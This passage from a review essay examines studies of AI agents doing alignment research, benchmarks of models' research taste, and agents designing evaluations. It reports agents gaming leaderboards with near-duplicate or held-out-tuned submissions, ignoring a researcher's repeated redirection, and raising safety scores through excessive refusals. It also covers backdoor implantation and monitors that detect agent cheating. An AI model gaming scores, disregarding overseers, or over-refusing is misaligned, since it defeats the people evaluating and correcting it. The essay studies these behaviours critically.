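Still, this is the most direct evidence so far on whether ideas are the bottleneck. It suggests that they aren't for these problems, at least when AARs already have a body of published methods and a reliable way to score new ones. The AARs already had more ideas than they could test, and the human proposals added to that surplus. The result fits the claim in Anthropic's April study that the difficulty is moving towards designing evaluations.

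### How similar the agents' ideas were

The AARs mostly improved on familiar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

According to Anthropic, the AARs did add something of their own by using activation steering to produce cleaner training examples for sycophancy. Activation steering changes a model's internal state as it writes, and the AARs used it to push the model away from sycophancy while it wrote the answers it would later be trained on. On jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, they also switched from ordinary fine-tuning to preference optimisation about halfway through, once preference optimisation scored better.

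It is hard to say how much this lack of variety hurt the AARs' results. Averaged over the ten failures, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of a run, and the rest came as the AARs improved the approach they had settled on. That is a sensible way to search if the approach is good, but because the AARs had stopped looking for others, they would not have known if there was a better one.

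An experiment on sycophancy shows how much the wrong kind of approach can limit progress. In one run, the AARs could use only plain fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, though they could construct any examples they liked. They proposed more methods than the AARs in any other run that Chen and colleagues compared, but closed only 4.5% of the headroom. In another run, the AARs could also train the model to match the probabilities that a frozen copy of itself gave to each possible next word. They closed 18.7%, and AARs with no such restrictions closed 26.4%.

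More proposals didn't make up for a poor choice of training objective. This is only one failure and one model, and each figure comes from a single run, but the difference between 4.5% and 18.7% is large. Some earlier systems had a similar restriction. The agent in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), for example, mainly chose the data and settings for ordinary fine-tuning, so it could not have proposed the kind of change that mattered most here.

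Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the AARs' working environment, again on sycophancy. All these results are for the first 150 scored methods.

| What the AARs could use | Headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Literature survey, internet and shared forum | 23.3% |
| Literature survey and internet, without the forum | 17.1% |
| Literature survey and forum, without the internet | 29.4% |
| Forum only | 20.7% |

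The survey appears to add almost nine points when the AARs have no internet access, and the forum about six. If the survey's benefit is real, published human ideas contributed to every run, including those that supposedly started without a human idea. But each row is a single run, and repeated runs varied by more than these gaps. The AARs also did better without the internet than with it. That difference is probably noise, which is a good reason not to rely on the others.

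To see whether less familiar ideas would work better, Chen and colleagues added a novelty filter. A language model with web access rated how surprising each proposal would be to a researcher who knew the literature, and the AARs could test only proposals that scored above 60 out of 100. The overall novelty rating of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41, so by this measure the AARs were about as original as the researchers even without the filter.

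On the benchmarks, the filtered search did better than the ordinary one on sycophancy and equally well on power seeking. Chen and colleagues then tested the winning methods in Petri, an open-source tool that uses one language model to try to provoke bad behaviour from another in conversation. In Petri, the novel method for power seeking was far safer than the ordinary one, but the novel method for sycophancy was worse than the ordinary one and barely improved on the untrained model.

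One run per failure is too few to establish whether novelty helps. The runs do show that the AARs could produce less obvious ideas when they had to, and that at least one of these was much better than the approach they would otherwise have chosen. The benchmark scores didn't predict which novel method would still work in conversation.

### Whether the fixes held up

Each failure had a held-out benchmark that the AARs never saw. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten failures, which is better evidence than the scores the AARs were trying to raise. In Petri conversations of one, three and five turns, the methods that Chen and colleagues selected reduced the bad behaviour on almost every failure. These methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the original targets.

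But the final gains in benchmark scores may have meant little. For prompt injection, Petri rated the untrained model 8.7 on a scale where 10 is worst. The median method among those with a valid score above zero reduced this to 2.5, and the winner reduced it to 2.1. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, the median method 5.4 and the winner 5.7.

For these two failures, a middling method worked about as well in conversation as the best of about 150. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, too few to tell whether the gains had stopped or slowed. If the same is true of other failures, many of the AARs' later ideas improved the benchmark score without making the model much safer.

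Another drawback of the fixes is that they could make a model less capable. To count as valid, a method had to pass tests of general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, but it failed only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's. Each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so a model could score roughly 11 to 13 points lower after training and still pass.

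All ten winning methods made the model worse at following instructions. The methods for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination each lowered the instruction-following score by between 9.5 and 12 points. Any one of the ten drops could be due to chance, but if they all were, some of the models should have improved. The winning method for reward hacking also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points.

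Anthropic's summary overstates the result when it says that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". Chen and colleagues first wrote that the methods preserved general capability, but later changed this to "largely" preserved. The lenient test may also have affected the comparison with humans, because an AAR team could use its 150 attempts to find methods just inside the limit, while a researcher whose single idea went slightly over it scored zero.

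### Larger models and an early version of Claude

Chen and colleagues also ran a week-long search on each of two larger open models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. Twelve AARs per model tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once, and Petri scored the results. The average rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger.

Both searches stalled before the week ended. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the best valid method came 80 hours before the end, and none of the 112 later submissions beat it. Scores could still have risen a lot, but the AARs mostly raised them by making the model refuse more. On the 32-billion-parameter model, 69 of the 73 rejected submissions made the model refuse too many harmless requests. One of these scored 48.0 overall on safety, more than twice the best valid submission's 21.6.

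Of the study's results, this one looks most like a shortage of good ideas. The AARs had processors, time and a working score, but they did not find a way to get the larger safety gains without the extra refusals. A person with a new approach might have helped more here than on the smaller models. But there may be no way to avoid the extra refusals in these models while keeping the larger gains, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

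The final experiment is the closest to what AI companies would want from automated alignment research, which is for one model to help align a more capable successor. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This version had received some training on alignment-related data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet could design the training data but not propose new training methods, so it had less room for new ideas than the other AARs.

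In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the gap between the early version's Petri score and a perfect one, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. That solution used only about 2,400 training examples, taken from simple templates and public datasets.

This is a much better sign for use on real systems than the failed Sonnet 4 test in the weak-to-strong study. But Sonnet 5 was trying to improve its score on the same Petri audit that Chen and colleagues used to judge the result, and the audit covered only ten failures. Anthropic's full training has to deal with many other situations, so its claim that the solution was "roughly 15,000 times more efficient" than its production procedure compares two jobs of very different sizes. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement would last through further reinforcement learning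 on other tasks, so it is not yet clear how much of the usual alignment training those 2,400 examples could replace.

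## Whether models can tell good safety proposals from weak ones

Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents could try about 150 methods on each alignment failure because a program scored every one. Most safety proposals have no such program, and even the simple prompting ideas in the second Stanford study took people weeks to test. When generating a proposal takes almost no effort and testing it takes that much work, somebody has to choose which proposals to test by reading them.

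Suppose a group has 100 proposals, 5 of them good, and can test 10. If it picks at random, it will test an average of 0.5 good proposals, and more often than not it will test none. A judge that reads all 100 and picks the ten that look best can improve on this. We can measure the judge's skill by showing it pairs of one good and one bad proposal and counting how often it prefers the good one, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

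| Judge's accuracy on pairs | Good proposals among the ten tested | Chance of testing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (random picks) | 0.5 | 42% |
| 60% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 77% | 1.9 | 90% |
| 100% | 5 | 100% |

These illustrative calculations assume that the judge's scores for good and bad proposals follow bell curves of the same width. A group picking at random would have to test about 37 proposals to find 1.9 good ones, so a judge with 77% accuracy saves almost three-quarters of the labour and compute. The 60% and 77% are the scores of the best model and human experts, respectively, on a recent test of this skill, though the test used unusually clear-cut pairs.

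### The TASTE benchmark

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how often models prefer the same safety proposals as experienced researchers. They began with 93 proposals that researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, which funds four-month projects on AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 used these to write questions that might have prompted them, such as what research would help if defences score well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks. The final set had 45 questions, including some that people wrote. Claude produced 80 proposals for each question, and several rounds of filtering left three per question, or 135 in total.

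Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals. Four of them read each set of three, scored each proposal from 1 to 5, and said how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could change their scores.

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal the researcher preferred.

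Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored highest of the 19 models at 60%. Kimi K3 scored 59%, Grok 4.5 scored 58%, and the rest scored between 41% and 56%. Baig and colleagues put expert researchers at 77%. They describe Fable 5 as narrowly above chance and all the other models as indistinguishable from chance.

Even Fable's result could be luck. If 19 models had guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best of them would have scored about 60% on average. But Fable improved when it reasoned for longer, from 48% at the lowest effort setting to 60% at the highest, which is some evidence of skill. Claude Opus 5, released six weeks after Fable, scored 51%.

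### Where the models went wrong

Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged the answers from both orders, but the models most sensitive to order still tended to score lower.

Models also favoured proposals that answered the question literally. Researchers and models were both told to judge the research rather than how closely it answered the question. But on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied mainly on how well each proposal answered it, compared with 5% on the other pairs. With the questions visible, Fable got 69% of pairs right when the proposals answered different questions, but only 31% when they answered the same one. Hiding the shared question raised Fable's accuracy to 47%, and raised the accuracy of five leading models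 by an average of 17 points.

These percentages are rough because they come from only eighteen pairs. The error is still worrying, because a research group would want a model to choose between several answers to the same question.

Models might do better if asked a narrower question. Baig and colleagues had five models say which proposal in each pair was more novel, and the answers matched the researchers' preferences fairly well, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.51. But the models' overall preferences had little to do with novelty. They closely followed the models' judgments of importance, which were a poor guide to what the researchers preferred. Choosing the more novel proposal might therefore raise a model's score on TASTE, but it might not identify better research, since ratings of ideas on paper had only a weak link to results in the Stanford studies.

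### How far researchers agree with each other

Before discussion, two researchers who had scored the same proposals preferred the same one 53% of the time, not much better than chance. After discussion, judgements made with strong confidence matched those of researchers outside the discussion 68% of the time.

Agreement rose only among the strong-confidence judgements, about a fifth of the total. Across all confidence levels, agreement after discussion was 49%, slightly lower than before. So discussion alone didn't cause the rise, and it may have done more to show researchers which of their opinions were well founded than to improve their opinions in general.

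Discussion did more than averaging could. Averaging the first scores of two discussion partners left agreement at 57%, no better than the 59% for confident first judgements. Transcripts suggest that discussion helped because a short conversation can correct misreadings and fill gaps in knowledge. Fable 5 sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause and found that one researcher had misread the proposal in 17% of cases and didn't know about relevant earlier work in 9%.

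Other disagreements were harder to settle. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations, for instance about whether a technique would work in new situations, and only an experiment could show who was right. In another 21% they disagreed about how much weight to give importance, novelty and ease of completion. Experiments wouldn't resolve that, because two people can accept the same results and still disagree about which project was more worthwhile.

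This makes the experts' 77% less impressive. Baig and colleagues estimated it from scores researchers gave after a discussion, on pairs they had selected as clear-cut. Before discussion, confident judgements with an equally large gap in scores agreed only 59% of the time when the proposals came from different questions. Fable scored 61% to 69% on the benchmark's pairs of that kind, depending on whether it saw the questions. The two sets of pairs aren't identical, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the model was about as good as a researcher working alone and that the experts' lead depended on discussion, which the models didn't have.

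Researchers also had only about six minutes to read and score each proposal and four more to discuss it. They might agree more if they spent an afternoon on each. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences, so the benchmark partly measures how well a model predicts that person's taste.

Baig and colleagues also ran a small trial under real conditions. In December 2025 they generated 40 proposals with an earlier system and entered the two they liked most in the first selection round for the Fellows Program, without saying that a model had written them. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last, and nobody noticed that either was AI-written. Two proposals are too few to show much about AI's ability to write good ones. The disagreement about quality is more informative, because the selectors put last a proposal that three people working on research taste had picked as one of the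 best two out of 40.

Nobody has carried out the 135 proposals, so TASTE's labels record researchers' preferences rather than how well the proposals work. A model with a perfect score would match the researchers' judgments, including any mistakes they share.

### Guessing which experiments researchers ran

Another way to test a model's judgement is to compare the experiments it proposes with those researchers ran. In July 2026 Dani Roytburg and a co-author posted *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research?* on LessWrong. They took four recent alignment papers, removed everything except the main finding, and asked seven models to propose the missing experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 then checked whether each proposal matched an experiment the researchers had run.

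With up to 64 proposals per attempt, the models together found all 8 of the missing experiments for one paper, 10 of 12 for another, 7 of 9 for a third and 2 of 7 for the fourth. Results varied more between papers than between models, and the small Claude Sonnet 4.6 found more on average than Fable 5 for each paper.

The fourth paper showed that training on a mixture of harmful and harmless data can produce a model that misbehaves only when a prompt resembles the harmful data. The five experiments that no model proposed were about inoculation prompting, in which researchers ask for the bad trait during training. Giving three of the models one of these five results as a hint helped only a little. Their failure looks like a real limit on their ability to connect one line of alignment research with another, though the request to complete a paper may also have encouraged them to stay close to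 its original experiment.

A proposal that matches nothing can still be good. For example, GPT-5.5 suggested reversing the data so that the formerly harmless examples became harmful, a sensible check that the researchers hadn't run. Zhong and colleagues offer some evidence that such proposals are weaker on the whole. In their blind expert review, AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, but this result too reflects opinions about untested ideas.

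The autocomplete study also contained an error, which a reader pointed out in the comments. The post claimed that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 had memorised one of the papers and left their results out of that paper's combined score. But Haiku came out in October 2025, before the paper did. It would also be odd for a small model to have memorised a paper that Fable had not.

The original check was to ask the models whether they recognised the text. Roytburg accepted that he had reported the wrong training dates, and suggested that the two models had probably claimed to recognise a paper they had never seen. He then gave every model the title and asked for the authors' surnames, and none correctly named any of that paper's authors. The critic didn't think any of the four papers had been memorised, so the mistake doesn't overturn the main results. The critic was more concerned that there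 were few papers and attempts, and that the prompts might not have brought out the models' full ability.

Models may also share preferences that differ from those of human researchers. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave models a research goal and the results so far, and asked which direction to pursue next. When models disagreed with the authors, several sometimes chose the same direction. If those shared choices are mistakes, a vote among models won't correct them.

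### Judgement scored against results

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of methods that published papers had already compared directly, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model. A predictor read a description of each method, without the results, and had to say which had won on more benchmarks. The test set had 1,585 pairs, and at least one method in each pair was newer than the training data of the main model, GPT-4.1.

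Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%. It scored 77% after fine-tuning on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and with help from a program that searched the older literature. Training it to reason before answering didn't help, probably because it learned from its own explanations, which were often poor.

Wen and colleagues understate the untrained models' performance by describing it as no better than random guessing. A model's answer counted as wrong unless it stayed the same when the order of the ideas was swapped, so a model that guessed afresh each time would score 25%. A score near 50% may therefore reflect some knowledge mixed with a lot of inconsistency.

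The comparison with people used 45 pairs on five topics, one of them alignment. Five researchers with relevant experience judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the trained system. The difference is only seven pairs, so the "large margin" that Wen and colleagues report could be due to chance. It is clearer that the experts showed no sign of being able to predict the winners.

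The researchers also didn't agree much with each other. On average, a researcher sided with the majority of their group 75.1% of the time. Five people voting by coin flip would side with their majority about 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

Published comparisons are also a weak test because authors rarely publish a new method that loses, so a predictor could do well just by picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that their system was about as accurate when the older idea had won. They also tested it on 33 unpublished comparisons from the second Stanford study, each between a new idea and a baseline, and it got 21 right. Random guessing would get at least 21 right about one time in twelve. Many of the Stanford ideas failed to beat simple alternatives, so always picking the baseline might have worked too.

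*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained in a similar way match or beat the leading general models. It doesn't test whether these models can usefully shortlist new ideas. Applying this approach to safety research would also require thousands of past comparisons with clear winners. Such comparisons exist for jailbreaks, but almost none exist for questions such as whether a monitoring method would catch a model that was trying to evade it.

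### Newer scores

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested whether current models can rank their own ideas. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each read seven new papers on language processing and proposed small experiments in sets of five. They ranked the experiments in each set and predicted the results. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments, and three models judged which had been most valuable.

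The experiments the models ranked highest were the most valuable ones more often than random picks would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that they were better than whichever experiment the model had written down first. The judges considered 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new, so there were plenty of worthwhile proposals. Two of the three judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were also among the six models Kanke tested, so the judgements of value may share flaws with the rankings.

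*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, using the reviewers' soundness scores as labels. Kanke cites its finding that models are strongly biased towards approval, and a judge that approves nearly everything is no use as a filter either.

Models do much better when they can learn from results as they go. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight machine learning problems, including one kind that involved making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model being tested only described experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so programming skill mattered little. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with 2.3 times less computing time (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123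 for a human expert.

This is the best evidence so far that models have some research taste, because experiments decided the score. It covers only part of what "taste" usually means, since people had chosen the problems. The successful runs also relied on known components. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found no components that were new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either.

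In a separate test, the same study had models forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments after seeing earlier results from the same run. The best model closed about half the gap in accuracy between a naive forecast, which repeats the last score, and the best forecast that random variation allows. A group could use forecasts of that quality to skip some experiments, but it would still have to run most of them.

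Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method on four of the problems. Claude Opus 5's efficiency on these fell from 1.12 times the experts' level to 0.54. The fall isn't statistically significant with so few problems, and the experts had worked with the score visible, so they might have fallen as far without it. With the scoring method hidden, Opus 5 and the older Opus 4.5 built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5 often used public datasets that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and the scores it got were often a poor guide to how well its methods worked.

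## Research agents without a fixed score to improve

Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, but a score still existed, and the models could guess roughly what it measured. Many research projects start with only a question, and the researcher has to decide what evidence would answer it. In 2026, three groups tested agents on work closer to this kind of research. One gave agents the research questions from unpublished papers, another asked an agent to design benchmarks, and the third ran teams of agents on alignment tasks whose scores captured only part of what the researchers wanted.

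### Two unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called shadow evaluation. An agent gets the central question of a paper that isn't public yet, works on it alone and writes its own paper. The original researchers then review the agent's paper as if for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question. Ordinary peer review would be a weaker test, since experiments at NeurIPS suggest a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first accepts.

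One question, from a team that included researchers at UK AISI, is close to alignment. A language model's persona, its stable pattern of behaviour, affects how likely the model is to do things such as cheat on a task. The agent had to find out whether changes to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, could control and combine separate traits of a persona. The other question was how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. These models can become less accurate without anyone noticing when new data differs from the old. The alarm had to detect the loss of accuracy without access to the correct answers, and stay silent when the change in the data did no harm.

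Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and was given no hypothesis to start from. It had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional credit for processors and full access to the web.

The agents managed the engineering almost entirely by themselves. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system folder, an agent found and fixed the fault. People stepped in three times, to repair a bug in the software that ran the agents, to extend the deadline by a day, and to ask for a more readable rewrite. Nine of the twelve collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve.

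Both papers were still bad. David Africa of UK AISI gave the persona paper a 2 out of 6 (rejection), and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the alarm paper a 1 (strong rejection).

### Which part failed

Africa and Nguyen both found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The problems came later and differed somewhat between the two runs.

The persona agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. It stopped after five hours, when the first method had shown some positive results, and ignored the other two. It then picked five traits by hand, such as cheerful and verbose, and trained models on small sets of text that displayed them. To check whether a model had acquired a trait, it mainly counted words typical of that trait, so a model that had learned only the vocabulary would have seemed to have a changed persona. When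 the agent later compared its method with a rival one on equal terms, its main claim no longer held.

The alarm agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours. It spent its remaining 100-plus hours on a paper arguing that the model's inner workings offer no useful signal for an alarm. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failures can't show that every approach would fail.

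Kirgis and colleagues criticise both agents for rejecting hypotheses on the basis of small or artificial datasets. Nguyen's review makes this criticism less convincing for the alarm agent. He wrote that, in his experience, the six signals the agent had tried really don't work, so it was probably right to drop them, but it lacked another idea to try.

So the agents succeeded at execution in the narrow sense of engineering, but they chose data and interpreted results poorly. They also ran out of ideas once their first ones failed. The Stanford studies could not have detected that weakness because they tested each idea only as written.

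Wen and colleagues' agents did better when they were free to revise their ideas. The agents here also revised constantly, but Africa observed that the persona agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as it went. This may be because the agents here had no score, such as PGR, to show whether a revision had helped. An agent writing a paper can always make the paper easier to defend by claiming less.

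AI reviews gave the agents a substitute for a score. A separate reviewing agent read the drafts and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It noted many of the faults that Africa and Nguyen later raised, but listed them among minor complaints, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to the one outside reviewing tool that had rated their early drafts favorably. The rejections don't show that models can judge research better than they can do it, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked equally good.

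Neither agent spent half of its model budget, and one declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the alarm question in OpenAI's own agent software and used up the $3,000 in just over two days. It spent most of the money trying hypotheses and had little left to test the one it chose. It did find a real dataset in which the new data differed from the old, whereas Claude had mostly created such differences artificially. Kirgis and colleagues still saw no novel contribution in its work.

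Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to compare them with. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process. Their co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into early conclusions. The agents had to hand in a paper whatever happened, which may have pushed one towards a negative result. Newer models may do better, as Claude Opus 5.5 did on Jaffe and Sherburn's problems, but those problems had a score to improve.

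### An agent that designs the test

Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move to designing evaluations. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, a study led by Meta, gave this job to an agent and varied how much direction it got from people. The agent built benchmarks for other research agents, in a loop with four steps:

1. The agent, Muse Spark 1.1, decides which ability to measure, collects sources and writes ten tasks, each with marking criteria and a model answer. The system checks that the model answers score at least 0.9 out of 1.
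2. Muse Spark 1.1 and a smaller model attempt the tasks.
3. Five judges, which are also Muse Spark 1.1, check whether the benchmark measures what it is supposed to, is correct, is solvable, is useful, and is sound overall.
4. The agent revises the hardest version so far that passed all five checks. The loop runs ten times.

The judges are necessary because broken or impossible tasks get low scores too. A task can also be too easy for reasons the score doesn't show. In one draft, notes in the files gave away the answers, and in another, the agent cited a university home page as a textbook chapter.

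In one run, the agent chose its own subject without human direction. In other runs, a person gave it either a single sentence about what to target or a detailed specification with hand-picked sources. Rebuttal Bench tests whether a model can tell if a paper's authors have answered a reviewer's criticism. Graveyard Bench is meant to test whether a model avoids proposing research ideas that earlier studies have refuted.

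Claude Opus 5 did not help build the benchmarks and attempted only the best version from each run. Lower scores mean a harder benchmark.

| Benchmark | Human direction | Claude Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Subject chosen by the agent | None | 98.0 |
| Rebuttal Bench | One sentence | 83.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench | Detailed specification and chosen sources | 65.9 |
| Graveyard Bench | One sentence | 90.7 |
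| Graveyard Bench | Detailed specification and chosen sources | 84.4 |

Without direction, the agent produced a benchmark that was nearly useless for measuring a leading model. Li and colleagues conclude that detailed direction helps a great deal, while a single sentence helps only marginally. Muse Spark scored 90 on the version of Rebuttal Bench the agent built unaided, 84.4 on the version built with one sentence of direction, and 43.5 on the version built with detailed direction, which fits that conclusion well.

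Opus 5's scores fit it less well. One sentence of direction accounts for about half the difference in score between no direction and detailed direction (14.9 of 32.1 points on Rebuttal Bench and 7.3 of 13.6 on Graveyard Bench).

None of these differences is precise. The unaided score comes from one run on a different subject, so the subject may explain some of the gap. Each benchmark has ten tasks, so completely failing one task instead of completely succeeding at it changes the score by 10 points, more than the 6.3-point difference between the two versions of Graveyard Bench.

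The detailed specification also came with sources, including real exchanges between reviewers and authors and records of clinical trials that had found no benefit. Li and colleagues didn't test the specification and the sources separately, so the sources might have led to harder tasks even with a one-sentence instruction.

A third benchmark, SilentTrain Bench, gives better evidence about the effect of instructions alone. It tests whether a model can fix bugs that make training worse without causing an error message. The agent had a detailed specification and sources from the start, but after five rounds Muse Spark still scored above 92. Li and colleagues then split the run in two. One copy of the agent continued alone, while the other got three instructions from a person: set a job that takes several hours, use complete code files instead of excerpts, and grade a repair by how the repaired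 code behaves.

Muse Spark scored 88.1 on the best version from the unaided copy and 64.2 on the best from the guided one. An Nvidia model that played no part in the revisions scored 83.8 and 48.8 on the same two versions. Both copies had the same sources and goal, so the instructions probably caused the difference, though there was only one run of each kind. The instructions weren't especially original. They read like advice from someone who had built benchmarks before and could see why this one was too easy, which is closer to judgement than to generating ideas.

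These results don't contradict Chen and colleagues' null result for human ideas, because people had already chosen the benchmarks in that study, whereas the agent had to do much of that work here. A stronger agent might also need less help. Muse Spark scored well below Opus 5 on the hardest version of Rebuttal Bench, so it was writing tests for a model that was better at the task than it was.

A harder benchmark can still test the wrong skill. According to its description, Graveyard Bench withholds the refuted idea and checks whether the model proposes it. But the sample task that Li and colleagues publish names the idea, which is to give farming households lockable boxes for storing pesticides. It also supplies the large trial in which the boxes failed to reduce poisonings, and the model has to say whether the trial refutes the idea. This tests whether a model can interpret a trial report,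 which is a different skill from avoiding refuted ideas. If the task is typical, the agent strayed from the benchmark's purpose and all five AI judges missed it.

### Two hundred submissions to read

Someone also has to find out what the agents did. Arcadia Impact's alignment team examined this problem in three case studies, each with a team of four to six Claude agents competing on a leaderboard. A typical run lasts about 16 hours and produces a couple of hundred submissions, each with a hypothesis and a result.

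In the first case, the agents had to teach a model groups of associated concepts, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in any that were missing. The score rose steadily, but one agent stopped its own experiment to copy a competitor, another skipped the public test to tune its method directly against the held-out score, and a third sent in the run of near-identical entries mentioned earlier. The researcher in charge knew the task well but wrongly reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work.

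The team discovered this through what it calls check-ins, in which it copies an agent's conversation partway through a run and asks the copy what its goal is and whether it would behave differently if there were no competition. Another model then rates how well the agent's goal matches what the researcher wanted. An agent could lie in a check-in, but the one submitting near-duplicates said openly that it was hoping for a lucky score.

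The researcher judged that case too favourably and another too harshly. The most open-ended task was to collect evidence and write a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were absorbing Claude's opinions. Language models graded the post, and they gave the same text 5.75 one time and 3.0 another. The agents noticed this and kept resubmitting the same text, so the post had barely changed after about 150 submissions. The researcher asked them to try something new, changed the scoring and gave them a human-written draft to build on, but each time they went back to resubmitting.

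A second run, with a different Claude model, went much the same way, and the researcher dismissed it completely. The check-ins showed that some of the agents had done real work. One restarted with an empty memory and began collecting data from the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it went back to trying to raise its score.

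In this case, the researcher wanted to know how Claude influences a research community, but the score had come to measure how much a few AI judges liked a piece of text. The team also suspects that fixing the conclusion in advance made matters worse, since the agents may have inferred that misrepresenting the evidence was acceptable.

In the most successful of the three cases, the agents had to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, and make it survive further training. Their early entries already reached the maximum score, so the score couldn't guide further improvement. The agents designed harder tests, improved their methods against those, and eventually found a way to make the backdoor last. A repeat run followed nearly the same course. The team attributes the success to the maxed-out score, because agents that can't raise their score are free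 to work on what the researcher wanted.

The unaided agent in the Meta study designed tests that were much too easy, but it had a harder problem than the agents at Arcadia because it had to decide what was worth measuring. The Arcadia agents already knew to measure whether the backdoor was still there, and could make the test harder by attacking the backdoor more strongly. Together, the two results suggest that agents can build their own tests once a person has stated the aim precisely, although the evidence is a handful of runs.

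Even the successful run was hard to check, because the agents' descriptions of their work became harder and harder to understand as the run went on. Kirgis and colleagues spent more than a hundred hours analysing logs, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by two members of the team, published by AI as Normal Technology. That is reasonable for a study of how agents fail, but a laboratory running hundreds of agents could not do the same for each one.

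Models could take over some of the reading, but they still miss a lot. Li and colleagues assembled 169 records of agents that cheated on machine learning research tasks, and asked eight models to identify the cheating commands. The median record was over a million characters long and contained 264 commands, and the median number of cheating commands was one. Claude Opus 5 did best. On average, it found 73% of the cheating commands in a record, and 70% of the commands it flagged were cheating. In 128 of the records, a language model had inserted the cheating afterwards, which may make it easier or harder to spot than real cheating. Every record contained some cheating, so the test doesn't show how often a monitor would wrongly flag an honest agent.

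### What people contributed

In Kirgis and colleagues' study, people supplied the questions and the final check, and the agents came up with respectable first ideas by themselves. In the Meta study, people mostly specified what to measure, which sources to use and, in one run, how to make the tasks harder. At Arcadia, people chose the tasks and the scores, then tried to check the results but misjudged two of the runs. A shortage of initial ideas was not the main difficulty in any of the three.

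It is less clear how much of a person's time the agents would have needed to do better, because Kirgis and colleagues didn't let anyone advise them on their research during a run. Li and colleagues' experiment with SilentTrain Bench suggests testing this by splitting a run in two at the point where the agent makes a bad decision. For example, the persona agent could have continued alone in one copy, and in the other Africa could have spent an hour telling it to try the two methods it had ignored and to use a better measure of personality. If the agent that got advice produced a good paper, one researcher could probably supervise many agents. If it soon made another bad decision, each project would still need a researcher for much of its length, and having agents do the engineering would save much less labour than it seems to.

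## Estimates of how far labour and ideas can replace compute

Even if AI agents did most of the research labour, somebody would still have to pay for the processors that run the experiments. If the amount of compute stayed fixed, the speedup would depend on how easily extra labour and better ideas could substitute for more compute. Economists have tried to estimate this for companies that build AI models, and their answers range from very easily to not at all.

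### What economists count as an idea

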